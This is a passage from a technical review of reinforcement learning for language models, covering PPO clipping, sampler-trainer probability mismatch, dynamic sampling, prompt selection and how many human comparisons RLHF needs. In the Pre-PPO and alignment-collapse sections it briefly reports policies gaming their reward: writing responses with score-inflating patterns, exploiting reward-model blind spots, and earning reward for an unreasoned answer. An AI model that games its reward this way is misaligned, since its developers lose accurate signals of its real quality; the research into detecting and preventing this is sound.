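| Common token | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

PPO would stop further increases for the rare token but let the common one keep falling, even though the common token's change is 19 times as large. This can block useful updates. For example, a token with a probability of 0.0001 loses its gradient once its probability reaches 0.00012. If the probability rose by 20% per batch, it would take about 47 batches to reach 0.5, even if every batch included the token in a response with a positive advantage.

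Clipping may hardly matter when the policy changes slowly. In their 2024 RLHF runs, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it helped slightly. But Qi and colleagues found that clipping slowed learning in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics with rule-based rewards. Removing both clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made learning much faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little, and removing only the lower one led to fast early progress followed by entropy collapse.

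Other methods change what gets clipped. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, CISPO limits each token's weight but still lets every token contribute a gradient. Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, blocks an update when the token's probability itself has changed too much, so in the example it would block updates to the common token sooner than updates to the rare one.

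DPPO also raised a learned reward faster and further than GRPO did when training Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both with the same 8-billion-parameter reward model. This comparison covers only the proxy reward, but the trained Qwen policy also reached a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside benchmark of general instruction following.

A few harmful updates can ruin a training run. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should have approached 100% accuracy. Methods without a limit on policy change collapsed despite very low learning rates. Blocking no more than 0.5% of all updates prevented this. The blocked updates were those for responses with a negative advantage in which a token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5.

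### When sampling and training software disagree

Even the first update on a fresh batch may use the wrong probabilities. Developers usually generate responses with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. The two load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they differ in numerical precision and in the order in which they add numbers, which affects rounding. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because a tiny difference can change which ones the token goes through.

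*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether this mismatch alone can cause a collapse. The team built a sampler, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. Both runs used REINFORCE to train a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with rule-based rewards. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534.

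GRPO did not prevent the problem in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its importance ratio uses the probability each token had when it was sampled, which the trainer can either recompute or take from the sampler. Recomputing it led to a total collapse after about step 1,665. Using the sampler's value avoided the collapse, but reward still fell to about 0.4, compared with about 0.93 in the exact-match run. The optimiser was improving the trainer's version of the policy, and those improvements did not always carry over to the sampler's version. In the first ten steps of a test on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to that indicated by their advantage, compared with none when the software matched.

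The usual measures of drift can miss such a failure. When the trainer recomputed the probabilities, the estimated KL divergence from the old policy stayed close to normal while reward was already falling. The average mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities can also be misleading. In reinforcement learning for the multimodal model *LongCat-Next* (2026), a single token often triggered a collapse. The sampler might give that token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer only 0.01, while the probabilities for other tokens in the same response differed by about 0.001. Logging the largest mismatch as well as the average is therefore useful.

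If exact matching is too slow or impractical, developers can correct the updates instead. The VeXact team came closest to the exact-match run by weighting each token by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, capping that weight, and discarding whole responses whose total mismatch was too large. In Qi and colleagues' tests, however, capping the weights made runs collapse sooner. They got stable training by measuring policy change from the sampler's own probabilities. This also removes the need to recompute those probabilities, which can cut the computation needed for training by about 25%.

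The experiments that isolated these failures used rule-based rewards, but the mismatch arises before any reward enters the calculation, so it can also affect RLHF. Its effect there is less certain because the large VeXact runs allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, far longer than most chat answers, and small differences have more chances to accumulate in longer responses.

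## Preparing the starting model and choosing prompts

Developers can prevent some stalls before reinforcement learning begins. They can train the starting model on example responses until its own responses differ in reward, and they can choose prompts where such differences occur. Both remedies follow from the theorem that the gradient is small when rewards vary little. The evidence for choosing prompts comes mostly from mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer, and some of it does not apply to preference scores.

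### SFT compared with simpler remedies

In 2023, Razin and colleagues tried four fixes for a stalled PPO run on NarrativeQA, the question-answering dataset on which a pretrained T5 model rarely attempted an answer. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Change to the run | Settings | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | default | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate | 10, 100 and 1,000 times the default | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
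| Higher temperature | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| SFT before PPO | default | 0.537 |

Rewards on test questions followed the same pattern, with 0.116 for plain PPO and 0.544 after SFT. Using a temperature of 1.5 gave 0.118, no real gain over plain PPO.

A higher learning rate fails because, as explained earlier, it does not change any prompt's share of the update.

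A higher temperature makes rare responses more common, but nearly all of them are useless. Sampling at a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The likely token's probability drops to about 0.03, and the policy almost always picks one of the 10,000. After a few such choices the text is gibberish, which gets the same low reward as the original habit.

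An entropy bonus has a similar flaw. In the earlier example, where the good response C has a probability of 0.0001, a bonus with a coefficient of 1 adds about 0.00085 to the gradient on C's logit, over eight times what the reward contributes. But it adds the same amount for every other equally rare response, and in a language model far more of these are useless than good.

SFT works because someone has already supplied good responses, and the supervised gradient does not weaken when the model would rarely produce them itself. After SFT with only 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled inputs, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. The increase in reward during PPO was 5 to 18 times as large as without SFT. These results come from a small model on a task where the reward is based on overlap with a reference answer, so the 1% figure does not show how many examples a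 modern chat model needs.

### When SFT goes on too long

More SFT can eventually work against the reward. Suppose a policy nearly always gives a poor response with a reward of 0. The example response used for SFT is decent and earns 0.7, while a better response that nobody wrote down earns 1. With a separate logit for each response and a learning rate of 1, SFT on the decent response has these effects:

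| SFT steps | Poor | Decent | Better | Standard deviation of reward | Reward gradient on the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.655 | 0.302 | 0.043 | 0.36 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.929 | 0.016 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

Two steps of SFT triple the gradient towards the better response. After ten steps, that gradient is half as large as before SFT, because the policy gives the decent response almost every time. Using several different example responses for each prompt would weaken this effect.

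Real models also lose variety during SFT, as the 2026 output-diversity study described earlier found on grade-school mathematics. A developer can watch for the turning point by sampling a few responses to each prompt at successive SFT checkpoints and scoring them with the reward model. When the spread of scores within prompts starts to shrink, further SFT is probably narrowing the policy.

### Dynamic sampling

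Even a well-prepared policy produces many zero-variance groups, in which every response earns the same reward. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged an ordinary GRPO run on mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8% produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced the best-known remedy, dynamic sampling. Each training step works as follows:

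1. Take a batch of prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. Check every response against the known answer.
3. Discard each prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and put the rest in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer prompts than the training batch needs, return to step 1 with new prompts.
5. Compute the advantages and update the policy.

If a fraction u of prompts survives the filter, filling the batch takes 1/u times as much sampling. At the survival rate in Yu and colleagues' run, that would be about 2.4 times as much.

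With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, dynamic sampling raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 42% to 50%. The team added it last, after several other changes, so the eight-point gain depends on those changes being in place. Training also converged sooner because it needed fewer steps. The extra sampling added little time, since in many systems the whole batch waits for its few longest responses anyway.

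If a fraction u of groups are informative, replacing the zero-variance groups with informative ones makes the expected gradient 1/u times longer without changing its direction. Adam largely cancels the extra length. The remaining gain is a less noisy gradient estimate, but an unfiltered batch 1/u times as large would contain just as many informative groups. Dynamic sampling therefore keeps the number of useful prompts per step constant as the policy improves, but it does not make the samples more informative.

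In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling with eight responses per prompt raised the training objective and used more compute per step, but did not improve accuracy. The objective rose partly because the calculation left out groups that contribute zero. The paper suggests that accuracy did not improve because the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and keep the inferior ones. The published DAPO filter cannot do this because it keeps or discards whole groups, so the experiment may have tested a different method.

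### Skipping prompts before sampling

Dynamic sampling identifies a useless prompt only after the policy has generated all the responses to it. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed GRESO, which uses earlier epochs to predict which prompts will be useless and skips them before sampling. This works because prompts that are useless in one epoch usually stay useless in the next few. In the team's tests, GRESO saved training time without lowering accuracy.

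Liu and colleagues measured this pattern in the tool-use experiments described earlier. Across most of training, a policy that had answered a prompt correctly on every attempt in one epoch had a more than 80% chance of doing so again in the next for single-turn tasks, and a more than 90% chance for multi-turn conversations. Their filter skips only prompts that the policy has fully solved in recent epochs, and a history of one or two epochs was enough. Skipping these prompts loses little, but the filter cautiously keeps those on which every response failed, because they may become useful as soon as the policy improves.

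That is also why filtering prompts only once, before training, is unreliable. Liu and colleagues cut their single-turn data from 63,000 examples to 2,300, partly by removing prompts that were too easy or too hard for the starting policy. Even so, most of the remaining prompts gave no training signal at any given time, and the useful ones changed as the policy learned.

### Moving samples to promising prompts

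Instead of discarding prompts, a developer can sample a few responses to each one and then concentrate on those whose rewards vary most. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, do this in four rounds with a method called VIGOR:

| Round | Prompts still active | New responses per active prompt | Total for an active prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | half | 4 | 6 |
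| 3 | a quarter | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | an eighth | 16 | 30 |

Each round keeps the half of the active prompts with the highest reward variance. Prompts get eight responses each on average, the same as in an ordinary run with groups of eight, and the update uses all of them.

On mathematics, VIGOR reached a target accuracy with up to 2.3 times fewer responses than GRPO. On programming problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, it matched GRPO's final result with 1.49 times fewer responses and raised the share of problems fully solved from 44.0% to 45.7%, averaged over three runs. Choosing prompts by variance worked better than choosing them by difficulty or at random.

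*Not All Rollouts Are Useful* introduces PODS, which saves computation at a different stage. PODS generates many responses but updates the policy only on the subset with the largest reward variance, which reduces the computation needed for updates but not for generation. The better method depends on how a system's time is split between generation and updates. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use runs, updates took three to five times as much computation as generation, so they adopted PODS. When Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics, generation took at least half the time. With 32 responses per prompt, PODS needed 5.3 times as many responses as VIGOR to reach the same result.

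### Drawing a signal from zero-variance groups

In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) keep zero-variance groups and give them an artificial advantage. Their method, RL-ZVP, encourages tokens in groups where every response is correct and discourages tokens in groups where every response is wrong, by an amount that depends on the policy's entropy at each token. All other groups receive the ordinary GRPO update. RL-ZVP raised accuracy by up to 8.61 points over GRPO across six mathematics benchmarks, and it also outperformed methods that filter out zero-variance groups.

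*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) restores differences in reward by adjusting the sampling temperature for each prompt, based on how earlier responses to that prompt scored. The paper reports better average accuracy on mathematics. A higher temperature did not help in the 2023 test, but it applied to every prompt in that test, and the model had not yet learned the task.

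Jiang and colleagues compared several of these methods under the same conditions. The table gives the average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | GRPO | GRESO, same number of responses | GRESO, about twice as many | RL-ZVP | VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.5 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.6 | 36.7 | 37.7 | 37.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 49.0 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
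| Phi-4-Mini-Instruct | 42.9 | 41.8 | 43.1 | 42.4 | 43.4 |

With the same number of responses, GRESO beat GRPO only once, by 0.1 points, and RL-ZVP beat GRPO on two of four policies. GRESO did better when it could generate about twice as many responses, which is expected if filtering helps mainly by filling each batch with informative groups. VIGOR beat GRPO by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The comparison disadvantages GRESO because its filter needs an earlier epoch to learn from, and the runs lasted only one or two epochs. The comparison also comes from VIGOR's developers, who had the most reason to tune their own method well.

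### The neglect of hard prompts

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that dynamic sampling biases training towards problems of middling difficulty, because hard prompts with a fixed number of responses are almost certain to be discarded. The bias comes from the fixed group size rather than from dynamic sampling itself, since GRPO without dynamic sampling learns just as little from a group in which every response fails. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore varies the number of responses per prompt.

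Methods that rely on a small pilot sample are more likely to drop hard prompts. VIGOR first samples two responses per prompt. Their rewards differ half the time for a prompt with a 50% success rate, but only 2% of the time for a prompt with a 1% success rate, so the hard prompt will usually be passed over for prompts that the policy already solves about half the time. Filters that act before sampling can even exclude a prompt for whole epochs, during which the policy may have become able to solve it.

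Some methods favour hard prompts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds fewer than 30 lines of code to DAPO to enlarge the advantages of rare correct responses. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives more weight to prompts with low or zero success, and finds this particularly useful when training from scratch.

Some evidence suggests that neglecting the hardest problems is sometimes helpful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how often a starting model solved them in eight attempts, then trained Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on each group. Problems of medium difficulty helped most, and those the starting model never solved helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together gave better results than training on the full dataset.

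When the team trained on one hard problem at a time, some runs improved the policy, but many made it worse than the starting model. The team inspected the harmful problems and traced the damage to rewards for poor responses. In a geometry problem, for example, the policy had written the correct answer with no reasoning, and the checker rewarded it. GRPO gives a rare success a very large advantage, so a lucky guess can dominate the update. Giving hard prompts extra weight therefore helps only if the rare high rewards reflect good responses.

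### When no response ever succeeds

Methods that select or reweight informative groups have none to use if every response to every prompt fails. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this case with a graph puzzle. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, and the model must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the path when the star had ten branches of length ten.

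A version of GRPO without division by the standard deviation scored zero, as did three methods meant for sparse rewards. All four did learn an easier puzzle that the model could solve about 20% of the time at the start.

- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the success rate of sampled continuations. Every continuation failed, so every step scored zero.
- Progress Rewards also scores steps, but with continuations from another model. Prakash and Buvanesh supplied helpers that solved the puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time. More than half the steps or close to it then received a signal, yet the policy still failed and often repeated characters. They suspect that the helpers' way of solving the puzzle was too different from the policy's.
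- Best-of-N-aware training rewards a policy for getting at least one of N attempts right, to encourage variety. When failure was almost certain, it produced very large negative updates that reduced the responses to repeated characters. A strong KL penalty prevented this, but the policy still learned nothing.

Changing the data worked: when the team mixed in an equal number of puzzles with five branches of length five, plain GRPO learned those and then began to solve the hard ones. The base-model barrier described earlier is a worst case, and in this experiment practice on one kind of prompt transferred to another.

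Training on easier puzzles helped only when the policy learned a skill that the hard puzzle also required. With two branches of length five, the policy learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of length two, it learned to look the answer up in the list. Neither habit helped on the hard puzzle. The right difficulty is hard to choose in advance, but mixing all four kinds of puzzle also worked. The study covers only one puzzle task and one small model, and the remedy still needs some prompts that the starting model can sometimes solve.

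Partial credit that does not depend on reaching the final answer is an alternative. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) broke mathematics problems into chains of sub-questions with checkable answers. When fewer than half of eight responses to a problem succeed, the policy also answers the sub-questions. A sub-answer counts only if all the earlier ones are correct. With four sub-questions, getting the first two right earns 0.25, getting all four right earns 0.5, and a correct final answer brings the total to 1. This stage raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over four benchmarks to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for GRPO.

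### Choosing prompts for preference rewards

RLHF seldom faces the extreme case, because a reward model can score one poor response above another, but that difference in score may be an error. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on prompt selection in this setting. The ByteDance team used PPO to train policies of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. The reward came from programs that check answers and from a generative reward model that compares each response with a reference.

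Adding five million new prompts to the original one million did not improve performance. The smaller policy had an overall test score of 37.7 with either set. With the larger set, performance peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined. For about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's response scored above 0.5, which means the reward model rated it above the reference. Manual inspection showed that many of these responses were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

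The team's selection method, Pre-PPO, therefore keeps only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, adjusted for differences between subjects, and adds them to the original million. On a harder test set, this raised the larger policy's score from 34.0 to 35.1. In tests with the smaller policy, the benefit appeared only after step 2,000, when the run without the selected prompts had levelled off. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

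The team also trained first on mathematics and code, where the reward is harder to exploit. With both changes, the larger policy scored 35.4, and human evaluators' overall rating rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Most of the larger policy's gain on the test set therefore came from the choice of prompts.

A small, well-chosen set of prompts may also be enough in mathematics. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

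Pre-PPO and dynamic sampling both remove prompts on which the policy scores very well, but for different reasons. A perfect score in mathematics means that the policy has nothing left to learn from the prompt, whereas in RLHF it may mean that the reward model is wrong. A low score does not prove that a prompt is useful, because the reward model may be unable to score the responses reliably, as with the HelpSteer3 prompts described earlier.

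The filtering rule needs changing for preference scores. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on tasks without checkable answers, describes dynamic sampling, but its rule still sorts responses into correct and incorrect. With continuous scores, a filter that removes only exact ties would keep nearly every prompt. A developer could instead require a minimum standard deviation within each group, but estimates from small groups are imprecise. For normally distributed scores, the typical error is about 41% with four responses and 27% with eight. Scoring errors also inflate the estimate. If the true standard deviation is 0.02 and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured value is about 0.054, so a prompt with almost no real signal can pass the filter.

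RL-ZVP is even harder to transfer because it treats a group with equal rewards differently depending on whether the responses are all good or all bad, and Bradley–Terry scores have no zero point that separates the two. Comparing each response with a reference, as Shen and colleagues do, would provide a zero point, but it would be only as reliable as the reward model's comparisons.

Selecting for a wide spread could favour the wrong prompts. Shen and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and measured how much the texts differed. On tasks such as creative writing and role-play, where a reward model had chosen the reference response, responses with very different wording received very different scores, but responses that differed subtly received nearly the same score. A spread filter would therefore pick prompts whose responses differ in crude ways. The team suspects that learning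 these crude differences early reduces the variety of responses and makes finer distinctions harder to learn later. They did not test this directly, and the amount of changed text is only a rough measure of how subtle a difference is. A developer who filters by spread can guard against this by having people compare the highest- and lowest-scored responses for a sample of the selected prompts.

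## How many human comparisons are needed, and which ones to ask for

RLHF uses responses generated by the policy and comparisons made by people. The policy can generate millions of responses using only computation, while every comparison takes a person's time. Filtering prompts or reusing batches reduces the number of responses needed, but it doesn't help when a run has stalled because the reward model was trained on too few comparisons to score the policy's current responses accurately.

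### More data under the usual methods

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models to see which resources improve RLHF's results when increased. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on over 200,000 prompts, the reward rose throughout, but scores on mathematics and programming improved quickly and then levelled off. Most of the benefit of sampling more responses per prompt came from increasing the number from one to four. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters.

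*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) overstates this study's findings by citing it as evidence that more preference data brings little. The study found that adding prompts for the policy stopped helping while the reward model scoring the responses stayed the same. More training data did improve the reward model, whose Best-of-N results rose almost linearly with the number of different mathematics questions, up to 11,000. Even this is only indirect evidence about preference data, because the labels marked answers as right or wrong and did not record human preferences.

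Aouad and colleagues' result is more relevant here. They found that when comparisons are collected in advance, the peak gold score grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. By their formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the peak score by only about 40%.

### Why old comparisons lose value

A comparison gives the reward model the most information when its outcome is hard to predict. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the gap between two rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.01 for a pair that people decide the same way 99% of the time, so the second pair gives about 1/25 as much information.

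Early in training, many pairs of answers to the prompt about the sky might contain one correct explanation and one muddled one. After a few thousand such labels, the reward model reliably rejects muddled answers and the policy stops writing them. The policy now has to choose between clear explanations that use different analogies. The old pairs don't compare explanations of this kind, so adding more of them strengthens what the reward model has already learned.

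Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained a proxy on a fixed set of comparisons and tested it on the responses that a policy produced during training. The proxy's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. A stale reward model becomes open to overoptimisation in the same way.

It also matters which responses are paired. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods, one drawing both responses from the current policy and the other pairing a response from the previous round's policy with one from the starting model. After three rounds the win rates were close, at 92.5% and 91.7%, but the average reward was 0.21 with the first method and −2.63 with the second, because beating the starting model had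 become too easy for those comparisons to be informative.

### Four ways to spend 200,000 labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much fresh, well-chosen comparisons can reduce the number needed. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning. They had 200,000 training prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, summarisation, mathematics and other subjects, plus 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

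A simulator replaced human annotators. It was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. To choose between two responses, it scored both, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and sampled a choice from that probability. The simulator was also used to compute the win rate, the average probability that it prefers the trained policy's response to the SFT model's.

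The team compared four algorithms, all of which collected labels in batches of 64.

| Algorithm | Responses compared | When the reward model and policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | From the SFT model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | From the latest retrained policy | Every 25,600 labels, each time restarting from the initial models |
| Online | Two at random from 16 by the current policy | After every 64 labels, in small steps |
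| Information-directed | The most informative two from 16 by the current policy | After every 64 labels, in small steps |

All four use a similar rule to update the policy. For an ordered pair of responses Y and Y′, the policy moves along

(P(Y beats Y′) − 1/2) ∇log π(Y) − λ ∇KL(anchor ‖ π)

P is the reward model's predicted probability that Y beats Y′. If P is 80%, Y gets a signal of +0.3. The algorithm also uses the pair in reverse order, which gives Y′ a signal of −0.3. The signal can't exceed 0.5 in either direction, so it is limited in the same way as the bounded rewards described earlier. The anchor is a running average of the policy's past weights, which works like a reference model that resets a little at every step. The divergence is summed over the tokens of Y.

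The online algorithm uses the reward model to get policy updates on 256 pairs from each batch of 64 labels. The policy trains on the 64 pairs that the simulator judged, and also on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses to each of those prompts. It then generates 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts and trains on the two best and two worst for each prompt.

### Choosing the pair to ask about

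Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. To choose among them, the information-directed algorithm adds 100 small networks to the last layer of the reward model, each paired with another network whose random weights never change. This creates an ensemble of 100 slightly different reward models that share almost all their parameters, so the total parameter count grows by less than 5%. The fixed random weights make the models' predictions differ at first. Training removes these differences on comparisons like those already collected, but they remain on other comparisons.

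For every pair, each member predicts the probability that the first response wins. The algorithm asks about the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. This differs from asking about the closest contest, as two imaginary pairs illustrate:

| Pair | Predictions of the ensemble | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the same answer | All members: 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two different answers | Half the members: 0.9, half: 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

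A single reward model would give both pairs a probability of 0.5. In the ensemble, every member gives the first pair a probability near 0.5, so its label would be nearly random. A label for the second pair would contradict the predictions of half the members. In the paper's example, the prompt asks whether a comment on water intake is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

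### Twenty thousand labels against two hundred thousand

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. It also needed fewer generated responses to reach that win rate, about 640,000 compared with 800,000, based on the described procedure, in which the online algorithms generate about 32 responses per label and the offline one about four.

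The better-known figure, a thousandfold gain at one million labels, is an extrapolation. The team fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each algorithm's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. According to these curves, the offline algorithm would need a billion labels to match the information-directed one at a million. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b must be a little more than twice as large for the new algorithm as for the old. The formula also assumes that both algorithms approach a win rate of 100%. The offline curve has to hold at 5,000 times the number of labels in the experiment, and a small error in either exponent, or a ceiling below 100%, would change the answer enormously.

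The measured tenfold gain is much better supported, but choosing better comparisons may not explain all of it. The offline policy trained on random pairs of responses, while the online policy trained on the best and worst of 16. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 16 differ on average by about three times as much as two random responses. The online policy therefore got a stronger training signal from the same reward model.

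The simulated labels were also tidier than human ones, because the simulator's choices follow exactly the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes. Real annotators disagree with each other and make careless mistakes, and the pairs that an ensemble disagrees on may be the ones that people find hardest to judge. Because the simulator both supplied the labels and measured the win rate, a policy that exploited its quirks would have looked successful. All the models came from Google's Gemma and Gemini families, and the team deliberately left out details needed to reproduce the results.

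Human labelling would add a delay that a simulator avoids. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and training has to pause in each one until the annotators finish.

### Online runs that collapse

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then "tank". A developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate, but both gave a lower win rate than their own solution. They added a small positive constant ε, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal:

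P(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε

Suppose the reward model gives Y a 55% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the two responses get signals of +0.05 and −0.05. With ε = 0.05 (chosen here for illustration), they get +0.10 and 0. The policy still learns to prefer Y, but training no longer penalises a response that narrowly lost. The nudge is the same as lowering the baseline from 0.5 to 0.45.

This success is puzzling because a constant baseline does not change the expected gradient, so the nudge should cancel out. The paper shows the benefit but does not explain it.

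Part of the answer may lie in how the algorithm samples. It draws candidate responses by choosing each token from the five most likely ones. If S is the set of those five tokens, the nudge contributes on average

ε Σ (π(y)/π(S)) ∇log π(y) = ε ∇log π(S)

with the sum over tokens in S. The result is not zero. It raises the total probability of the five likely tokens and lowers that of the thousands of unlikely ones. Training on the best and worst of 16 responses also breaks the cancellation, since these are not a random sample.

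Other work suggests why this could prevent a collapse. Lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, which nobody has checked for quality. In a case study on tasks with checkable answers, *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that continued training on wrong answers led a model to produce unlikely and sometimes garbled text. Hou and colleagues had already shrunk negative rewards by a constant factor to stabilise training without a critic, which is loosely similar to the nudge.

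Two theoretical papers link a lower baseline to a more cautious policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline amounts to adding a term that imitates an older policy's responses. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove that with stored data, a lower baseline makes the policy avoid responses that the data cover poorly. Their guarantee then requires the data to cover only one good policy, rather than every policy that training might visit. The online algorithm uses almost fresh responses, so these results apply to it only loosely.

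*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives a different explanation. In online training, the policy's responses determine the next reward model's training data, but the usual policy gradient ignores this influence. The policy can then exploit a blind spot in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting responses can reinforce the error. In the paper's small-network tests, this happened most readily when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. A penalty that approximates the missing part of the gradient prevented the collapse in those tests and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

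However, a feedback loop cannot be the only cause, because *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes RLHF runs that collapsed early while training against an existing reward model. A KL penalty helped stabilise them, as did averaging the loss over whole responses instead of tokens, which limited growth in response length. The nudge acts only on the policy's updates, which fits an explanation based on harmful negative updates better than one based on the reward model. But a more cautious policy would also weaken a feedback loop, so the nudge's success does not establish which explanation is correct.

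### How optimism can waste comparisons

Theorists measure how well a learner performs by its regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds of comparison. If regret grows in proportion to T, the policy is not improving. A classic way to keep regret low is optimism, treating an uncertain option as if it were as good as it could be given the data. The learner then tries the option and either gains from it or finds out that it is worse than assumed.

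*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimism can fail when feedback comes from comparisons. Suppose response A earns 1 while B and C earn 0, and the first comparison is between B and C. An optimistic algorithm that measures rewards relative to A still has uncertain estimates for B and C, so it favours them and keeps comparing them with each other, although only a comparison with A would help. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for e^(R/λ)/2 rounds, where R is the largest reward the algorithm allows. With R = 1 and λ = 0.05, that is over 240 million rounds.

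Always comparing against the reference model causes a different problem. Suppose the reference model nearly always writes a response worth 0, and two better responses are worth 8 and 10. Against the poor response, these win 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so it would take thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. Compared directly with each other, the response worth 10 wins 88% of the time.

Li and Yan instead compare a response from the newest policy with one from the policy before it, and measure uncertainty relative to the current policy. Their regret bound grows as T^((λ+1)/(λ+2)) over T rounds, so the bound on the average shortfall per round falls as T^(−1/(λ+2)). With λ = 0.1, cutting that bound to a tenth takes about 126 times as many comparisons. The proof covers a problem with no prompts and a fixed list of responses, and part of the bound grows with the square of the list's length.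 The result is therefore useful for choosing which comparisons to ask for, but gives little indication of how many labels a language model needs.

Choosing the pair with the largest ensemble variance follows the same principle, since it selects the two responses whose difference is most uncertain. The method's weakness is that all 16 candidates come from the current policy. If the policy almost never produces the best response, annotators will almost never see it, whichever rule selects the pair.

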